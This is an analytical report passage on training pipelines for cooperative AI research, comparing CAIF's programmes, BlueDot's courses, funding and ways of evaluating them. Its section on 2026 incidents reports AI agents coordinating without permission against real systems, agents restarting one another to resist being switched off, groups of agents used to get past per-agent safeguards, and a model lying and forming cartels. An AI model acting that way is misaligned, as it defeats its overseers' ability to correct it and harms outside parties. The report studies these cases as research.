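At least two names from Concordia turn up again in CAIF's other programmes. Manuela Chacon-Chamorro, from the Colombian team, attended the summer school in Marlow the following July. Akash Kundu, whom Smith and colleagues list under the AI safety group Apart Research, is probably the same Akash Kundu who worked on similarity-based cooperation as a Cape Town fellow. Apart Research had run a hackathon with CAIF before Concordia, so Kundu may well have found the field without the contest.

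## Whether separate training makes up for the gap

Oscar Duys and Joseph Low finished the Cape Town fellowship in April 2026. By August they had a poster at the summer school in Toronto, where the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave it an honourable mention. Claude Formanek, who won best poster there, had managed research in Cape Town and also holds a CAIF doctoral fellowship. People can now move from one cooperative AI programme to the next, so adding up participants across programmes would count some of them two or three times.

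The table compares the programmes, with BlueDot's general AI safety courses in the last row.

| Programme | Pipeline step | People a year | What applicants need | Cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | First contact, first project | 197 in 2024 | Programming | $134,175 grant for Melting Pot | A few contestants reappear in other programmes |
| Online course | Grounding | Not published | Ease with academic papers, some experience in beneficial AI | Not published | None published |
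| Summer school | Grounding, contacts | 45 in 2026 | Written work on the subject | About £3,000 a person in 2024 | 74% more motivated in a 2024 survey |
| University courses and labs | Grounding, supervised research | No overall count | A university place | $3.5 million announced for FOCAL | Research papers; some former trainees now teach or supervise |
| MATS places paid for by CAIF | Supervised research | 2 in 2024–2025 | Depends on the mentor | About $17,000 each | Both hoped to publish |
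| PIBBSS track | Supervised research | Up to 6 in 2025 | Training in another discipline | £14,533 from CAIF in 2024 | One paper, perhaps begun before the track |
| Cape Town fellowship | Supervised research | 10 in 2026 | No fixed career stage | About $20,500 each, as planned | Posters; too early to judge careers |
| PhD fellowship | Funding | 14 in 2026 | A doctoral place or plans for one | $7,600 a year each, plus extras, from 2027 | None published |
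| BlueDot's courses | First contact, grounding in AI safety | 2,000–3,000 | Little for the first course | Free to participants | "100s" now work on making AI go well |

### Where people get stuck

Supervised research has the most support of any step, since a newcomer can apply to three fellowships as well as the university labs. Doctoral funding looked almost as good in 2025, when eight of the 16 fellows got the full package. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* no longer offers tuition or living stipends. Fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, along with travel to the foundation's events and small equipment grants. They will also need to apply for an extension every year. This helps students whose universities already pay them a salary, but it won't make a doctorate possible for anyone else.

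Separate training does much less to introduce new people to the field. The contests were the only programme in the table that could easily reach people who weren't looking for cooperative AI, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) hasn't announced another since Concordia. Another way to reach them is to lend material to general courses. CAIF mentions in its accounts for 2024 that Impact Academy India used a short part of the curriculum for a module in its AI Safety Careers Course. CAIF has also said it wants to support reading groups and courses in other parts of the world.

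Someone could object that the field has plenty of interested people. More than 1,000 people applied for ten places in Cape Town. CAIF's main grant programme received just over 350 applications in 2024 and funded three, worth £657,000 in total, with two more under revision.

But a lack of money doesn't seem to have held CAIF back. It ended that year with £2.72 million in unrestricted funds, when its policy required only about £150,000. It then made its guidelines more specific, hoping to fund more and better projects. In the first round of the doctoral fellowship, CAIF judged 30% of the applications relevant and of high quality. Its accounts list 150 applications, so about 45 would have met that standard, for 16 places. So many people want support, but far fewer know the subject well enough to propose something CAIF will fund. CAIF's standards may have been too strict, but if they weren't,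 the field would gain most from people who encounter the subject early enough to learn it before they apply.

### How many would have to switch?

General courses train many more people. BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and has raised $71 million. If the higher figure of about 12,000 is taken as an upper limit, it trains 2,000 to 3,000 people a year. The summer school has 45 places in 2026, which is 1.8% of the midpoint of that range, 2,500.

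That comparison flatters the school, because some of the 45 would have worked on cooperative AI without it. Suppose that a share e of them enter the field only because of the school. Suppose also that a share r of the BlueDot participants who become interested in cooperative AI go on to be researchers in it. To match one year's school, the share of BlueDot participants who would have to switch is

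45e / 2,500r.

Nobody has measured e or r, so the values here are purely hypothetical.

| Share of the 45 who enter because of the school | If every switcher becomes a researcher | If one switcher in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.36% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Since the school now asks for previous written work on the subject, the bottom row is probably more accurate than the top one. If one switcher in ten becomes a researcher, about 23 of 2,500 participants (0.9%) would then have to switch. A good hour on cooperation could conceivably persuade that many. But BlueDot's total includes people on its biosecurity and governance courses. If only 500 people a year take the technical course and nobody else would consider switching, the required share rises to 4.5%, which seems high for a single hour.

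The calculation also treats the two kinds of training as competing, but r depends on what happens to people after they become interested. Someone who leaves BlueDot curious about cooperation still needs to learn game theory, find a supervisor and get funding. Without the separate programmes, r would be much lower, and a better syllabus would mostly produce people who are interested but have no way into the field.

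### What a separate route does better

The easiest advantage of separate training to defend is its depth. CAIF's course requires more than 27 hours of reading and exercises, and no general course could fit that much on one subject. BlueDot's technical course has 18 minutes on cooperative AI, and even tripling that wouldn't prepare anyone to work out why two LOLA learners can make each other worse off.

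The university route also depends less on CAIF. Courses on multi-agent systems existed before the foundation did, and most would continue if it closed. A student who takes one can discover cooperative AI through economics or computer science, without having worried about AI safety.

This matters because such people are unlikely to sign up for an alignment course. CAIF's doctoral fellows include a cognitive scientist who studies social norms, and its contests attracted staff from a Colombian bank. An alignment course with a better unit on cooperation would still have missed most of them. BlueDot reaches people from many professions, but through their concern about advanced AI, which a specialist in voting rules may not share until someone shows them how it connects to their work.

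Supporters can also point to the doctoral fellowship's 240 applications for 2026, more than in its first round, and to the "rapidly growing interest" the Cooperative AI Foundation sees in the field. A sceptic would answer that interest in AI of every kind grew over the same period, and that the chance of up to $40,000 a year attracts applicants to any subject. The 2027 round, which has no stipends, will be a fair test. If about as many people apply by 20 December 2026 as in the year before, they are probably interested in the research.

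### Who never finds it

The main weakness of a separate route is that people have to know it exists. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes its summer school as part of a longer journey that often begins with the online course, but it doesn't explain how people find the course.

BlueDot's staff look for promising people during the technical course, introduce them to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships, and give small grants to those who want to start a project. BlueDot names eight programmes that its alumni have gone on to, including MATS, ERA and ARENA, and none is devoted to cooperative AI. Participants spend 18 minutes on cooperative AI and then get personal help to enter a different field. This help probably influences careers more than anything on the reading list.

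Researchers can still move into cooperative AI after an alignment fellowship. Three of the 14 doctoral fellows CAIF chose for 2026 mention MATS in their profiles, and two of them were already working on groups of agents there. So CAIF can pick up researchers who were trained elsewhere. But its list of fellows includes only people who made the move, so we can't tell from it how many others at MATS would have liked the subject but never met a mentor who worked on it.

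Changing direction also gets harder with time. After a year of interpretability research, someone has a supervisor, half-finished papers and a reputation in that area, and would give up part of all three by moving, while a first-year student would give up almost nothing. A short early reading may therefore be worth more than a generous fellowship three years later, even though the fellowship teaches far more.

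### One funder and a small circle of teachers

Most of the money behind these programmes comes from one funder, Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF's income in 2024 included $3.0 million from it, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. At that year's exchange rates, that was nearly all of the £2.36 million CAIF received in grants. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows that almost all of CAIF's income in 2022 and 2023 also came from donations.

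Macroscopic Ventures is also the original source of both CAIF's grant to FOCAL, the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and the larger sum announced alongside it. If that funder lost interest, the best-known laboratory and the main foundation could both run short of money.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) training programmes wouldn't collapse at once if its funding stopped, because its reserves at the end of 2024 would have covered about 19 months of spending at that year's rate. Other programmes depend less on CAIF's funding. CAIF lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the Cape Town fellowship's supporters, and universities pay for most of their own teaching.

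The foundation's funding also reflects its view of what is worth studying. According to Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, one aim of the Cape Town fellowship was to channel talent into research areas that CAIF had identified. This isn't improper, and other funders could support fellows on different subjects. But when the same foundation writes the introductory course, chooses the doctoral fellows and awards the grants, a mistake in its priorities can affect all three.

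The teachers overlap as well. Five of the eight mentors in Cape Town have lectured at the summer school: Vincent Conitzer, Joel Leibo, Tan Zhi Xuan, Zhijing Jin and Lewis Hammond. Of the other three, Max Kleiman-Weiner has a CAIF grant and mentored the two scholars CAIF sponsored at MATS, and Michiel Bakker supervises one of CAIF's doctoral fellows. Gillian Hadfield, Audrey Tang and Jesse Clifton, who were CAIF trustees in 2025, have also taught at the school.

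Cooperative AI has few experts, as any young field does, but they don't all think alike. The Toronto lecturers included a legal scholar and a specialist in fair division and voting. Alignment courses were hardly more diverse at the start, when Richard Ngo put together the syllabus that thousands of people later read. But alignment has since gained many funders and employers who disagree with one another, so a student who dislikes one agenda can find another more easily than a student of cooperative AI can.

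CAIF's trustees evidently see the dependence as a problem. Their spring 2026 advertisement for the foundation's first chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer*, lists "building a diversified funding base" among the duties. It also says that CAIF's activities, priorities and even its idea of what cooperative AI means may have to change.

*CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would start in October. Goebelbecker came from the UK's AI Security Institute, where she worked on strategy while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. She also co-founded Second Day, a nonprofit that builds talent pipelines into the social impact sector. With this background, she may well take an interest in training, though two months is too short to tell.

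### Does anyone need more of these researchers?

Training people for a field makes sense only if the field can use them. The clearest sign of demand for cooperative AI researchers is the research fund that CAIF opened in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. The fund is worth up to $10 million, nearly twice what CAIF spent in total from 2022 through 2024.

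The partners want research on what happens when different owners' agents interact in large numbers. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists four areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to identify themselves and make commitments, and ways to monitor whole populations of agents. Applicants could request up to $300,000 in the lower tier or up to $1 million in the upper tier, so the money would pay for about 33 projects at the lower limit or ten at the upper.

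Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, some of the $10 million can support newcomers, because grants can pay doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. If a fifth of the money went to doctoral students at a hypothetical $50,000 a year each, it would support 20 of them for two years. But projects last only one or two years, shorter than most doctorates, and Schmidt Sciences normally pays a year at a time, depending on progress. Universities and other nonprofits receive the money, so a student would first have to persuade a professor who has a grant to take them on.

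Google DeepMind's involvement is a better sign than the sum itself. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the company acknowledges that most safety evaluations test models in isolation and that it lacks the tools to predict how large groups of agents will behave. CAIF had been making this argument for years, but it has a reason to, whereas a company that sells AI models has less to gain from announcing that its tests are incomplete.

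The British government's fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, had more than £27 million (about $34 million) for some 60 projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The multi-agent fund could be nearly 30% as large. That figure overstates the smaller field's share of total funding, because alignment also gets a great deal of money elsewhere, including from AI companies. But it is still far above the highest share of required work on the subject in BlueDot's alignment and technical courses, which is 2 to 4%.

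People trained in cooperative AI may also be able to get money from the larger fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists game theory and economics among the fields the Alignment Project covers.

The incidents of 2026 made the subject more urgent. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses three cases, including one disclosed in late 2025. In two of them, AI agents under test coordinated without permission and acted against real outside systems. In the third, people used a group of agents to get past safeguards designed for one agent at a time.

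William Anderson, a research strategist at CAIF, concludes that a group of agents can lack safety properties that all its members have. Suppose Alice's and Bob's assistants share a long task, and each restarts the other if it stops. Each obeys when its own user switches it off. But when Alice switches hers off, Bob's assistant restarts it, and she can't stop it for good without Bob's help. Anderson cites a proof of a similar result, that agents which individually accept correction may resist it as a group. Its first author, Akash Agrawal, was at MATS before becoming a CAIF doctoral fellow, so a researcher whose work bears directly on these incidents has had both kinds of training.

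However, the incidents support only part of the field's case. The agents that coordinated without permission were mostly copies of one company's model, and the problem was that they cooperated too well. Alice and Bob's original problem, in which faithful assistants to different people fail to cooperate, played little part. A company that wants to prevent a repeat might hire a specialist in monitoring before one in bargaining.

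Game theory becomes more useful when companies train agents to compete. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents with conflicting instructions for the same software project began to sabotage one another. In another case, a model that Anthropic had trained to withstand hostile agents lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business. The company dropped that training from a later model, and the behaviour disappeared. Developers want agents that can't be exploited, don't exploit others and don't collude, and seeing how those aims conflict takes some knowledge of mixed-motive settings.

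Evidence about jobs is much weaker. Google DeepMind employs several researchers who teach in CAIF's programmes. Anderson writes that CAIF wants to hire experienced researchers and mentor junior ones, but it averaged only six employees in 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) includes a post on the hiring needs of more than ten AI safety organisations, most of which wanted people who could "hit the ground running". If that holds for cooperative AI, supervised research will help applicants more than another reading course.

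Governments have shown interest in cooperative AI but have not clearly created jobs in it. When Britain was setting up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, Hammond and colleagues were preparing multi-agent tests to propose to it. CAIF also helped draft the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and reports that later drafts included most of its additions on multi-agent risks. A company that follows such a code needs someone to assess those risks, but it could give the task to its existing safety team. That would be a reason to teach the basics of cooperative AI to people training for alignment jobs.

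### What would have happened anyway

When the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) decides which research areas to fund, it asks whether the work is "likely to be done anyway". The same question applies to training. A programme's counterfactual effect is how much it changes what its participants would otherwise have done, and none of CAIF's published figures measures that.

Tilli writes that CAIF's impact report concentrates on what the foundation did and why it expects those activities to help, partly because many of the projects it had funded weren't finished. CAIF's 2024 accounts also describe the reporting as mostly about short-term execution. CAIF judges its events by surveys and review meetings.

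This was a reasonable position in early 2025, but it becomes less reasonable each year. The first summer school was more than three years ago, and most of its 50 or so participants must have finished a degree or changed jobs since then. CAIF could ask them what they do now.

The results of general courses don't settle the question either. Of the 10,000 people BlueDot has trained, "100s" now work on making AI go well, which would be between 2 and 10%. Some of these people had surely decided on such a career before they enrolled.

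Even a small programme can evaluate itself with more than a single survey at the end. Condor Camp, an AI safety camp in South Africa, had 24 participants in November 2024. The organisers' report, hosted on Manifund, compares participants' answers from before and after the camp and records what they did next. Before the camp, 15 participants worried that they didn't know enough to enter AI safety, and fewer did afterwards. A third later applied for entry-level positions, and 8% reached the later stages of selection.

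Those percentages amount to eight people and two people, and the organisers had no comparison group, so the figures can't show that the camp caused anything. But they cover applications, which take effort, as well as how participants felt. CAIF could collect the same data from its own participants cheaply. It could also ask every applicant where they first heard of cooperative AI, which would show how many came through alignment courses.

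Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would work for the doctoral fellowship as well as for the summer school. Going by CAIF's accounts, about 29 first-round applicants submitted relevant, high-quality proposals but didn't become fellows. As with the summer school, CAIF would need to combine several rounds.

An experiment in a general course could test how the gap affects applications. Suppose BlueDot randomly gave half of 2,500 participants an extra hour on cooperative AI and the other half an hour on something else. If 2% of the first group and 1% of the second later applied to a cooperative AI programme, the difference would be about twice its standard error, just enough to take seriously. BlueDot would have to assign whole discussion groups rather than individuals, because participants talk to one another, and that would make the result somewhat less precise. It would also need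 CAIF's help to find out who applied.
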